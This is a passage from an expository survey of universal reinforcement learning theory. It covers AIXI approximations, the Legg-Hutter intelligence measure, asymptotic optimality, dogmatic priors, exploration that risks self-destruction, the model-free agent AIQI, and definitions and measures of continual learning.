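To build the mixture, the agent writes each history as a string of bits and uses suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. Each leaf of a tree represents one pattern of recent bits and counts the ones and zeros that have followed it. After a ones and b zeros, the estimated probability of another one is (a + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7. The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving less weight to trees that take more bits to write down, to imitate the weight 2^(−K).

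There are 26 such trees of depth three or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. The experiments used depths from 32 to 96, which allow far too many trees to calculate each one's prediction separately. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, avoids this by storing one large tree and working up from the leaves. At each node, it averages the prediction made by stopping there with the prediction made by looking further back. This gives exactly the average over all the trees, and the time per bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

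The program planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of going through them all. Each simulation starts from the present history and draws percepts from the mixture. The search favours actions that did well in earlier simulations, but returns to those it has rarely tried. Beyond the part of the tree already explored, it chooses actions at random until it reaches the planning horizon, then uses the total reward to update its value estimates. As the number of simulations grows, these estimates converge to those of a full expectimax search.

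The test problems were small. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's location correctly 85 percent of the time. The other problems included mazes, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a poker game with three cards. The agent was not given the rules and had to learn each problem from its percepts.

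On eight of these problems, MC-AIXI came close to the best possible score, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. It needed 5,000 steps of experience and a tenth of a second per action for the simplest maze. The tiger problem took 25,000 steps and over ten seconds per action, and the poker game took five million steps. Deep search clearly helped in a version of the tiger problem where the agent had to sit to listen and stand to open a door. MC-AIXI averaged a reward of 3.97 per step on this version, while a simpler planner with the same learned model averaged −0.97.

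The largest test was the partly hidden version of Pac-Man, which has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

The approximation lost two of AIXI's main features. It considered only candidate environments that depend on a limited number of recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. Its planning horizon, which was four steps in Pac-Man, was also too short to capture the full value of information, so the researchers had to add random actions, which AIXI does not use, to make the agent explore enough.

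Aslanides later demonstrated how much such an agent depends on its list of candidates. In a small grid with one hidden source of reward, an agent whose candidates each placed the source on a different square did well. Another agent judged separately whether each square held a source, and it earned less because it kept searching after it had found the only one.

### An upper bound on intelligence

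AIXI's main use today is as an ideal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter reviewed more than 70 definitions of intelligence and proposed that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over computable environments μ and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The last column of the table of expected totals is such a score on a very small scale, with two environments of equal weight.

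Apart from details about which environments the sum includes, Υ(π) is the value of π in AIXI's mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. This makes it the most intelligent possible agent only if Υ is a good measure of intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues, a group mainly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, use the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. They place artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median human. Superintelligence must outperform large organisations of human experts at almost everything, and AIXI is the end point, which real systems can only approach from below. They do not propose to measure the score because, like AIXI, it is incomputable.

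They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the trained model. One should compare a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data. Even then, a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular benchmark.

They also think the theory gives some reason to expect that current methods can go much further. Training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal prediction, to which developers would then add planning. They call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern engine.

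Theorists still use AIXI as a starting point for new agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of environments, then develops an agent that predicts its own future reward instead of modelling the environment.

Critics have questioned both the weights and the neglect of the amount of computation required. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for a definition of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to be useful in ours. Restricting the list of environments would require strong assumptions about our world.

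*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which respondents judged nine definitions of intelligence. The most popular, which 56 percent endorsed, came from the researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI starts with very little knowledge, but it has unlimited computing resources.

AIXI's incomputability also limits what it can represent. Its list contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, so none of them contains AIXI itself. As a result, AIXI can't model itself as part of the world or reason correctly about a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this with a different class of environments, which allows for other universal agents.

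## What can an agent be guaranteed to learn in an arbitrary environment?

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can lose all future reward through an unlucky first move. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example of Hutter's with two environments. In one, pressing the left button leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every later step, and pressing the right button leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in, and it can't go back once it has pressed a button.

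Hell is a trap: once there, the agent can never regain the reward it could once have had. An agent that presses left with probability p expects a fraction p of the possible reward in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it expects no more than half.

This rules out a guarantee that holds for ergodic MDPs. Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses over its first m steps compared with the best policy for its true environment. In an ergodic MDP, a good learner's regret grows more slowly than m, so its average loss per step tends to zero. In the heaven and hell example, every agent has a regret of about m/2 or more in one of the two environments. Any guarantee that covers all computable environments must therefore be weaker than the one for ergodic MDPs.

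### Notions of optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment on the list and better in at least one. It is Bayes optimal if it has the highest average value under a given set of prior weights. AIXI is Bayes optimal by definition under its own weights. In the example with two buttons, pressing either button is Pareto optimal, and which one is Bayes optimal depends only on which environment has more weight.

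Asymptotic optimality ignores what the agent has already lost. It concerns the shortfall, V*(h) − V(h), where h is the history the agent has actually reached, V* is the best value still available in the true environment and V is the value of the agent's own policy. (Values here run from 0 to 1, the value of a reward of 1 at every step.) There are three main versions:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the shortfall tends to zero with probability 1.
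- Under asymptotic optimality in mean, the expected shortfall tends to zero.
- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average shortfall over all steps so far tends to zero with probability 1.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates the weak version from the strong one. An agent chooses between a lever that always gives a reward and one that never does. It pulls the rewarding lever except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its mistakes become so rare that its average shortfall goes to zero, but the shortfall still rises again with each mistake.

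An agent in hell meets all three standards, because no action there is better than any other.

### Why Pareto optimality is trivial

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

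Suppose a rival policy does better than policy π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Another environment can produce the percepts of that history and then give reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this second environment, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

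Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each is designed to reward one policy and punish its rivals. Each is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. Buddy environments are also POMDPs with finitely many states, so restricting the list to such POMDPs does not exclude them.

### A prior that enforces a dogma

Bayes optimality distinguishes between policies, but which policies are optimal depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected future reward stays above a small threshold.

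The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows the policy π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the agent first deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small ε.

While the agent obeys π, both parts predict equally well, so its belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent for ε = 0.01. Deviating is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, it obeys. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because fear of hell keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy.

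On the two-lever machine, such a prior could make AIXI keep pulling the right lever, which earns 0.5 coins per turn on average, even though alternating levers would earn 0.7. In a task of predicting bits, it could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that considers only its next reward avoids this problem in the bit-prediction task, because it ignores any later losses the prior predicts.

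A poor choice of universal machine causes a pure predictor only a limited number of extra errors, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. AIXI's actions, however, affect what it observes, and under a dogmatic prior it never takes the actions that would show that the prior is wrong.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. When there are two possible actions, each program on their machine begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one at one step. Averaged over all settings of these bits, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of percepts. All policies are then equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

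These results undermine the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which is the agent's average value under universal weights. For a suitable choice of machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum, and an AIXI built on one machine can score almost the minimum on another. Requiring short interpreters between such machines and an ordinary machine would not exclude all of them. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction has to describe π, which takes few bits if π is simple. The requirement also depends on first choosing which machine counts as ordinary.

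### When AIXI stops exploring

Even a sensible prior does not make AIXI asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, and Leike retells the argument. In the environment it uses, one action gives a reward of ½ each time. The other leads into a stretch without reward that lasts about as long as the agent looks ahead, and then back to the start. If AIXI entered this stretch infinitely often, it would learn to expect almost no reward just before entering. But the true environment keeps at least its prior weight w, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable, and repeating the first action there gives ½. AIXI must therefore expect at least w/2, so it can enter the stretch only finitely often.

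So AIXI stops exploring at some step. Another computable environment behaves identically up to that step, but from then on the neglected action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. In that environment, AIXI keeps receiving a reward of ½ per step and never discovers the higher reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a numerical example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A doubtful action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives "never" a weight of one half and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, trying the doubtful action once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for always taking the safe action. If the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability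 that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

### Agents that keep exploring

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to go on testing alternatives that look bad. Researchers have found several ways to arrange this:

| Agent | How it explores | Results for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
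| AIXI | Only when it expects exploring to pay | Bayes optimal, but not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses |
| BayesExp | In bursts, whenever it expects to learn enough | Weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | By acting on one randomly drawn environment at a time | Optimal in mean, but not strongly optimal |
| Inq | At random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more | Strongly optimal if its effective horizon is bounded |

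Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities. It follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon and then draws again. When a safe action's reward is high enough that AIξ never tries the risky one, a Thompson sampler with equal weights on the good and bad environments still draws the good environment half the time, and then takes the risk.

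The method works because the weight of the true environment never falls to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing that environment, or one like it, and gathering experience of the best policy. If another environment wrongly implies that more reward is available, the agent eventually draws it, acts on it and lowers its weight when the reward doesn't appear.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to an environment for a whole horizon. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent repeatedly sets out towards a reward that isn't there. After one step, the best choice is to turn back, but the agent continues, and for γ = 0.9 it then falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but Cohen and colleagues later list it as weakly optimal.

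No deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. It must repeatedly explore for long stretches in case the world has changed, and if the world hasn't changed, it performs below the optimum during each stretch. An agent that randomises can make the probability of exploring at any given step shrink towards zero. In 2016 nobody knew whether this was enough for strong optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proved that it is by introducing an agent called Inq, but left open whether any agent can achieve the same when its horizon keeps growing.

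These guarantees hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence, and meeting them can mean losing a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues consider a machine with 101 levers. The first gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If the first lever falls short by 0.001, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling it and loses 0.1 over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and loses about 50.

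Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared approximations of these agents on a ten-by-ten grid with one hidden source of reward. Thompson sampling usually earned less than AIξ, despite its better guarantee. It picked a square, walked there and waited, whereas AIξ kept moving through unexplored squares. Planning was also limited to six steps ahead, so a Thompson sampler that sampled a more distant square had no useful plan. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per action, because planning with a single environment takes less computation.

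### Optimism

An optimistic agent picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those still plausible and follows the best policy for it. Suppose the list of candidate environments is finite and includes the true one, and every environment in it is deterministic. The value the agent expects is then at least as high as the best value it can actually achieve. If it earns noticeably less than it expected, some percept within its effective horizon must contradict the environment it was relying on, and it removes that environment from the list. The number of serious errors is therefore at most proportional to the number of environments.

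*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proved asymptotic optimality for finite lists of environments and for compact classes, which are infinite but can be closely approximated by finitely many environments. Sunehag and Hutter later improved the error bound for environments composed of separate laws, each predicting only part of what happens. The new bound grows with the number of laws. If ten parts of a world each follow one of two possible laws, there are 1,024 possible environments but only 20 laws.

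They prefer optimism to bursts of pure exploration, such as those in BayesExp, because they consider such bursts irrational. An agent that seeks only information may investigate an option worth somewhere between 0 and 0.3 even when another is certain to be worth at least 0.7. An optimistic agent would never do this, because even the highest possible value of the first option is below 0.7.

But an optimist can walk into a trap. If it destroys itself, it makes no further errors and so satisfies the bound. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a pessimist could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on the list, and the optimist could then choose among the rest. In the heaven and hell example, this rules out both buttons, so the optimist has no action left to choose.

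### When mistakes are recoverable

Low regret becomes possible again if the true environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues define this by comparing two agents at step t. One has followed the optimal policy from the start, while the other has followed the worst possible policy and now switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values tends to zero as t grows. In the heaven-and-hell example, the difference stays at 1.

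In a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has an average regret per step that tends to zero. The proof also assumes that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

An environment can fail to be recoverable even when the agent's mistakes do no permanent harm. On the two-lever machine with γ = ½, the best value available is about 1.53 coins if the agent did not just pull left, and 1.27 if it did. An agent that arrives at step t in the wrong half of the cycle is behind by 0.27 coins, however large t is, so the machine is not recoverable. With a constant discount factor, a one-step delay always reduces the value by the same amount. If the agent instead looks further and further ahead as t grows, the delay becomes negligible, and every finite POMDP in which the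 agent can always get back to any state is recoverable.

### AIQI, an agent without a model

All these agents keep a list of possible environments, but many practical learning programs are model-free, which means they learn how good each action is without predicting what it will lead to. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives the first optimality proof for a universal agent of this kind. The agent, AIQI, predicts its own return (its discounted future reward) for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without planning ahead. It chooses at random instead with a small fixed probability τ.

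AIQI uses a mixture like AIXI's, except that the candidates are rules for predicting returns. A return over the next H steps isn't known until H steps have passed, so a record of all past returns would always be missing its latest entries. AIQI therefore keeps N records, one for each position in a cycle of N steps, and each contains only every Nth return, with N at least H. If N is 104, the record used for a prediction at step 500 includes the returns from steps 396, 292 and so on, which are all complete by then.

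AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to an error ε, which the designer can make as small as they like. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to predict 66 steps of reward, set N to 104, round returns to 1,000 levels and explore with probability 0.001.

The predictions assume that AIQI will keep behaving as it does, so each one measures the effect of changing only the present action. This is enough because a longer plan can improve a policy only if changing a single action after some history would also improve it. The random actions ensure that the predictions also become accurate after action sequences AIQI would otherwise never take.

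The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the candidates include the correct rule for predicting AIQI's returns. For AIXI, the list only needs to contain the true environment. But AIQI's returns also depend on its own later actions, which depend on its predictions and therefore on the list. Listing all computable rules would not solve this, because an agent that uses a mixture of them all is generally not computable. The paper's solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may also consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. The correct rule is among the candidates if they are all the rules that a program with this oracle can estimate, and the environment is also of this kind.

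AIQI may choose badly if it learns from a history that some other policy produced, because it learns how well that policy would do after each action. AIXI learns about the environment itself, so it can make good use of another agent's exploration.

### How thorough exploration can destroy an agent

An asymptotically optimal agent has to test everything repeatedly, including things that might destroy it. Cohen and colleagues made this precise with a theorem about any event, such as "the agent gets destroyed", that is accessible infinitely often. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero such that following the policy for k steps from a certain type of situation causes the event with probability at least ε. The situation must recur for ever, and a program must be able to recognise it. For example,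 destruction is accessible infinitely often to a robot that passes a cliff every day, if driving towards the edge for ten steps would probably take it over.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the value the agent can obtain does not approach the maximum of 1. Under these conditions, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible. For a weakly optimal agent, the result covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

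To see why, suppose the agent drives towards the cliff 50 times, survives, and never tries again. Some computable environment matches the agent's history so far but gives a reward of 1 forever after the 51st attempt. In that environment the agent would forever miss the maximum value, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. It must therefore try again, however many times it has tried before. If each attempt has a one percent chance of destroying it, the chance that it is destroyed is 63 percent within 100 attempts and 99.996 percent within 1,000.

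Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself, so losing them all would mean losing most of its abilities. They acknowledge that destruction might also become inaccessible for other reasons. For example, if someone fences off the only cliff, the theorem's second alternative holds even though the robot has lost nothing of value.

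The same result holds for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, even where heaven is possible. A simpler argument gives the same conclusion for AIQI. At every step, AIQI takes each of its |A| actions with probability at least τ/|A|, so the probability that its next k actions form any given sequence is at least (τ/|A|)ᵏ. If some such sequence could destroy AIQI and the opportunity to carry it out keeps recurring, AIQI will eventually be destroyed.

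AIXI's tendency to stop exploring therefore looks more sensible, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, even though he might have been missing a great deal. But a cautious agent relies on its prior to decide what is too dangerous to try, so caution protects it only if its beliefs about untested actions are roughly right. A dogmatic prior can make every alternative look disastrous.

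Cohen and colleagues propose getting those beliefs from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from doing so, and otherwise maximises expected reward as AIXI does. If its effective horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's true policy, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero.

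They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. However, the guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes the way is safe. A mentor who takes dangerous actions will also take them when Mentee defers to it.

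## What does it mean for an agent never to stop learning?

Thompson sampling and Inq explore for ever because they have to do well in every computable environment. Abel and colleagues ask which particular problems require endless learning. Go does not, since an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning without losing anything. Abel and colleagues call a reinforcement learning problem continual if all of its best agents never stop learning. To apply this definition to any agent, meaning any function from histories to actions, they need a way to tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether it is still learning.

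### Learning as switching between simpler agents

Their solution is to describe a learning agent as one that switches between simpler agents. An agent basis is any non-empty set of agents. On the two-lever machine, for example, a basis might consist of two fixed policies, "always left" and "always right". A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history:

σ: H → basis

After a history h, the agent does whatever the chosen base agent would do after h. Then a new observation arrives, the history grows by one step, and the agent applies the rule again to choose a base agent.

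A basis generates a set of agents if, for each agent in the set, some learning rule over the basis behaves the same way as the agent. Their behaviour has to match only after realizable histories, those with positive probability when that agent acts in the given environment. The two fixed policies generate every agent that chooses its lever without randomness. The alternating agent, for instance, follows a rule that picks "always right" after a left pull and "always left" at all other times.

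An agent sometimes reaches a basis if there is at least one realizable history after which it behaves like a single base agent forever. Otherwise, it never reaches the basis. Suppose an agent alternates between the levers unless its first ten pulls all produce a coin, in which case it pulls right from then on. The probability of ten coins in a row is only about 2 percent, but that is enough for the agent to count as sometimes reaching the basis, while the agent that always alternates never reaches it.

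An agent is a continual learning agent relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A continual reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance such as average or discounted reward, a set of available agents, and a basis. The basis must be a smaller set within the available agents and must generate all of them. The problem is continual if none of the best-performing available agents ever reaches the basis.

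By this definition, the lever machine is a continual problem when the available agents are all the deterministic ones, the measure is discounted reward and the basis is the two fixed policies. The best agent alternates forever and so never settles on either policy, but it follows one simple rule from its first pull and learns nothing about the machine. Abel and colleagues treat switching as the outward sign of learning, and claim only that an agent behaves as if it were searching through a basis. They prove that any agent in any environment can be described this way with any of infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent itself.

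They also prove that no program can determine, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent sometimes reaches the basis.

### Ten MDPs that take turns

In their experiment, the environment switches between ten MDPs that share states and actions but have different transitions and rewards. In the version they illustrate, the agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewarding squares change. The probability of a switch is 0.001 per step, or one switch every 1,000 steps on average. The agent observes the current state but not which of the ten MDPs is active.

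Abel and colleagues compared two agents that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action for each observation. Each new experience moves an estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards the latest result. Both agents took a random action 15 percent of the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest estimate. One agent kept α at 0.1, so an experience retained only 1 percent of its initial influence after 44 further updates. The other gradually reduced α to zero, as is usual for making the estimates settle in a single MDP. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

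The basis in this experiment contains every policy that acts on a fixed table of estimates and explores 15 percent of the time. Each MDP has a different best policy, so any table an agent settles on will be the wrong one after a switch.

The experiment supports the claim that stopping learning hurts performance here, but it does not show that a constant step size is the best way to continue. An agent that kept ten tables and recognised the active MDP from its recent rewards could do better. It would count as a continual learner even after it had learned everything about the ten MDPs, because it would keep switching tables.

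Abel and colleagues also apply the definition to labelling images or other objects. Each base agent is a fixed classifier, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The problem is continual if the objects or their correct labels keep changing so much that every best agent has to keep switching classifiers, but not if one classifier stays best for ever.

### The choice of basis

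In a continual problem, no agent in the basis can be optimal. Such an agent reaches the basis immediately, since it behaves like itself from the start. If it were also optimal, not every optimal agent would keep switching, and the problem would not be continual.

This theorem suggests that one can easily make a continual problem ordinary by adding a best agent to the basis. On the lever machine, one can add the alternating agent to the two fixed policies. The enlarged basis still generates all the available agents, but it now contains the best one. The problem is no longer continual, although the machine, the rewards and the available agents have not changed. Abel and colleagues prove that for every continual problem, some change of basis has this effect, unless the only available agents are the base agents and the best ones.

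In response to the objection that the definition is empty, they conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence has to refer to some arbitrary set of this kind. They also argue that designers have little freedom in practice. Someone who builds a neural network of a certain size has already chosen a basis, in which each base agent is one setting of the network's weights. Memory and computing power limit the network's size, and the training method is the learning rule.

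This reply works well for a network that responds only to its current input, but a network with a memory can adapt without changing its weights. A language model with fixed weights, for instance, adjusts its answers to the text it has already read. If a base agent is a setting of the weights together with this ability, the model has settled on one base agent, but if base agents respond only to the latest input, it may keep switching between them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, accept that this kind of adaptation could count as a rule for continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited amount of remembered text is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions earned a reward.

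### Judging an agent by the situations it reaches

Abel and colleagues still identify the best agents by a measure such as expected reward. Bowling and Elelimy want to replace this too. They think four foundations of reinforcement learning are unsuited to continual learning: the MDP, the search for a fixed product such as an optimal policy, expected total reward as the measure of success, and test environments that restart. The four support one another, which makes it hard to give up only one. For instance, researchers who seek an optimal policy need assumptions that guarantee one exists and an agent can find it, and they tend to test their programs in environments that satisfy those assumptions.

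They propose instead to keep only the environment as a function of histories and to judge the agent's behavior throughout its life, without separating training from testing. They consider average reward an unsuitable measure. If an agent cannot go back, its average may be high only because it happened to end up in a good part of the world.

They assume that a reward function can express the agent's goal and that the agent sorts histories into a finite number of agent states. At each step, its learning rule selects a policy, which gives the probabilities of actions in each of these states. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the selected policies, such as "whatever policy you were going to use, always pull right instead". The deviation regret after T steps is

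ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ ( E[ Gₜ | φ, hₜ₋₁ ] − E[ Gₜ | hₜ₋₁ ] )

where the sum runs over the steps t from 1 to T. Here hₜ₋₁ is the history that the agent has actually reached before step t, and Gₜ is the discounted reward over the next H steps. The first expectation assumes that the agent applies the deviation from step t onwards, and the second that it continues as usual. The discounting starts afresh at every step, so later situations count as much as earlier ones. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret tends to zero for each of them.

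On the two-lever machine with γ = ½, "always left" and "always right" both have an expected discounted reward of 1.0 at the start, but their deviation regret differs if H is large enough for later rewards to be negligible. After the first step, an agent that always pulls left is always in the situation where left was the last lever pulled. From there, continuing to pull left is worth 0.2, while pulling right from then on is worth 1.0. Its regret for not changing to "always right" is therefore zero at the first step and 0.8 at every later one, which averages 0.72 over ten steps and approaches 0.8 over more steps. An agent that always pulls right has no regret for not changing to "always left", because both policies are worth 1.0 in every situation it reaches.

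The result depends on which deviations one considers. If the agent's states record which lever it pulled last, alternating is also a possible policy, worth 1.53 whenever the agent last pulled right. The agent that always pulls right therefore has a regret of 0.53. Bowling and Elelimy treat the agent's policies as its basis in the sense of Abel and colleagues, so the choice of basis still matters.

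They tested the measure on a simulated swimming robot, in a task they had modified so that it never restarted. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used algorithm, for 50 million steps and repeated the experiment ten times. In every run, the agent improved for a while but had failed by about 20 million steps. For the deviations, they used copies of the agent's neural network saved at different times during training. Once an agent had failed, the best of these copies would almost always have earned more reward from the same situation. A falling average reward would have revealed the failure, but the deviation regret also showed that the agent's network was capable of better behaviour.

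### Objections to deviation regret

We can't observe what an agent would have earned by deviating from its policy, but Bowling and Elelimy argue that we can estimate it if the agent chooses its actions with enough randomness. We multiply the rewards it did earn by a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the deviation divided by their probability under its own policy. For example, if an agent chooses between two levers with equal probability, three left pulls in a row get a weight of 8 for the deviation "always left", and any other sequence of three pulls gets a weight of 0.

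Bowling and Elelimy prove that this estimate approaches the true regret if the agent always gives every action a probability of at least some constant c above zero. But the weights can be as large as 1/c^H, which is ten billion for c = 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, so the estimate may need an enormous amount of experience to become accurate. Like AIQI, such an agent is also in danger wherever it repeatedly has the chance to destroy itself.

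Another objection to deviation regret is that it ignores the different situations an agent would have reached by deviating earlier. Bowling and Elelimy leave these out deliberately, and explain why with a world of two states. The agent starts in state 2. Each step it stays there gives a reward of 2, while each step it stays in state 1 gives 1. Switching between the states gives −10. With γ = ½, always staying in state 2 has a value of 4. An agent that has explored and ended up in state 1 can get only 2 by staying there, but switching back would give −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. Bowling and Elelimy see no point in comparing this agent with one that never left state 2, because it cannot undo its earlier switch. Staying in state 1 is now its best option, so it has no deviation regret if it stays. If γ were above about 0.92, switching back would have a higher value than staying, and an agent that stayed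 would have regret.

Deviation regret therefore also cannot rank agents, which Bowling and Elelimy concede is a fair objection. Suppose an agent's first action, chosen with no prior knowledge of the options, determines whether it plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock, or Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to get the easy game will earn more than an excellent learner that gets Go, so expected reward mainly measures the luck of the first move. Deviation regret measures how well each agent has adapted to its own game, but the two results are not comparable. Bowling and Elelimy accept that public rankings of learning programs may still have to use expected reward.

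An agent could also have zero regret by entering a place where nothing it does matters. In the heaven and hell example, an agent in hell has no regret, and it also satisfies every version of asymptotic optimality. Bowling and Elelimy suggest slowly increasing the horizon H, so that an agent with a distant way out would eventually regret not taking it. If there is no way out, they regard the agent as doing the best it can. Under this measure, an agent therefore has no reason to avoid an inescapable trap if it sees no better option within its horizon before entering.

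### Can a continual learner return to earlier states?

Bowling and Elelimy describe grid worlds and Go, where an agent can return to any state, as cases where continual learning is unnecessary. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, prove that continual learning is compatible with the ability to return to any state. They use Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning and conditions related to ergodicity, such as the requirement that some policy leads from each state to every other. A continual problem may satisfy or violate such conditions.

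Their example of a continual problem that satisfies them has one state and two actions. One action gives the better reward for n steps, then the other does for m steps, and this pattern repeats forever. The agent can always return to the only state, but it must keep changing its action. Their example of the opposite case has two states with no way to get from one to the other. The best action in each state keeps changing, so the agent must keep adapting wherever it starts.

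One could object that the position in the reward cycle is part of the world's state in the one-state example. The world then has n + m states, and a fixed policy that depends on this position is optimal. Whether the problem is continual again depends on whether the basis includes such policies. The question of changing rewards does not arise for the lever machine, because its rule never changes and it needs only two states. Each state can be reached from the other, yet the best agent never settles on "always left" or "always right".

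The theorem removes a logical objection to assuming that an agent can recover, but Bowling and Elelimy's main argument concerns the real world, where situations do not recur. Behdin and colleagues give practical examples, including irreversible failures, shutdowns and users who leave a service for good. In such cases, the long-run average reward depends on early events and may hide important differences between agents.

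Rojas and Lee nevertheless prefer average reward to discounting for continual problems. If an agent discounts from a fixed starting point, rewards after 6,000 steps have almost no weight in the assessment, even with γ = 0.999. Deviation regret avoids this because its discounting restarts at every step. Rojas and Lee also model a changing world as a sequence of MDPs, and they require only that an agent can move freely within each MDP, not between them.

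### Small agents in a big world

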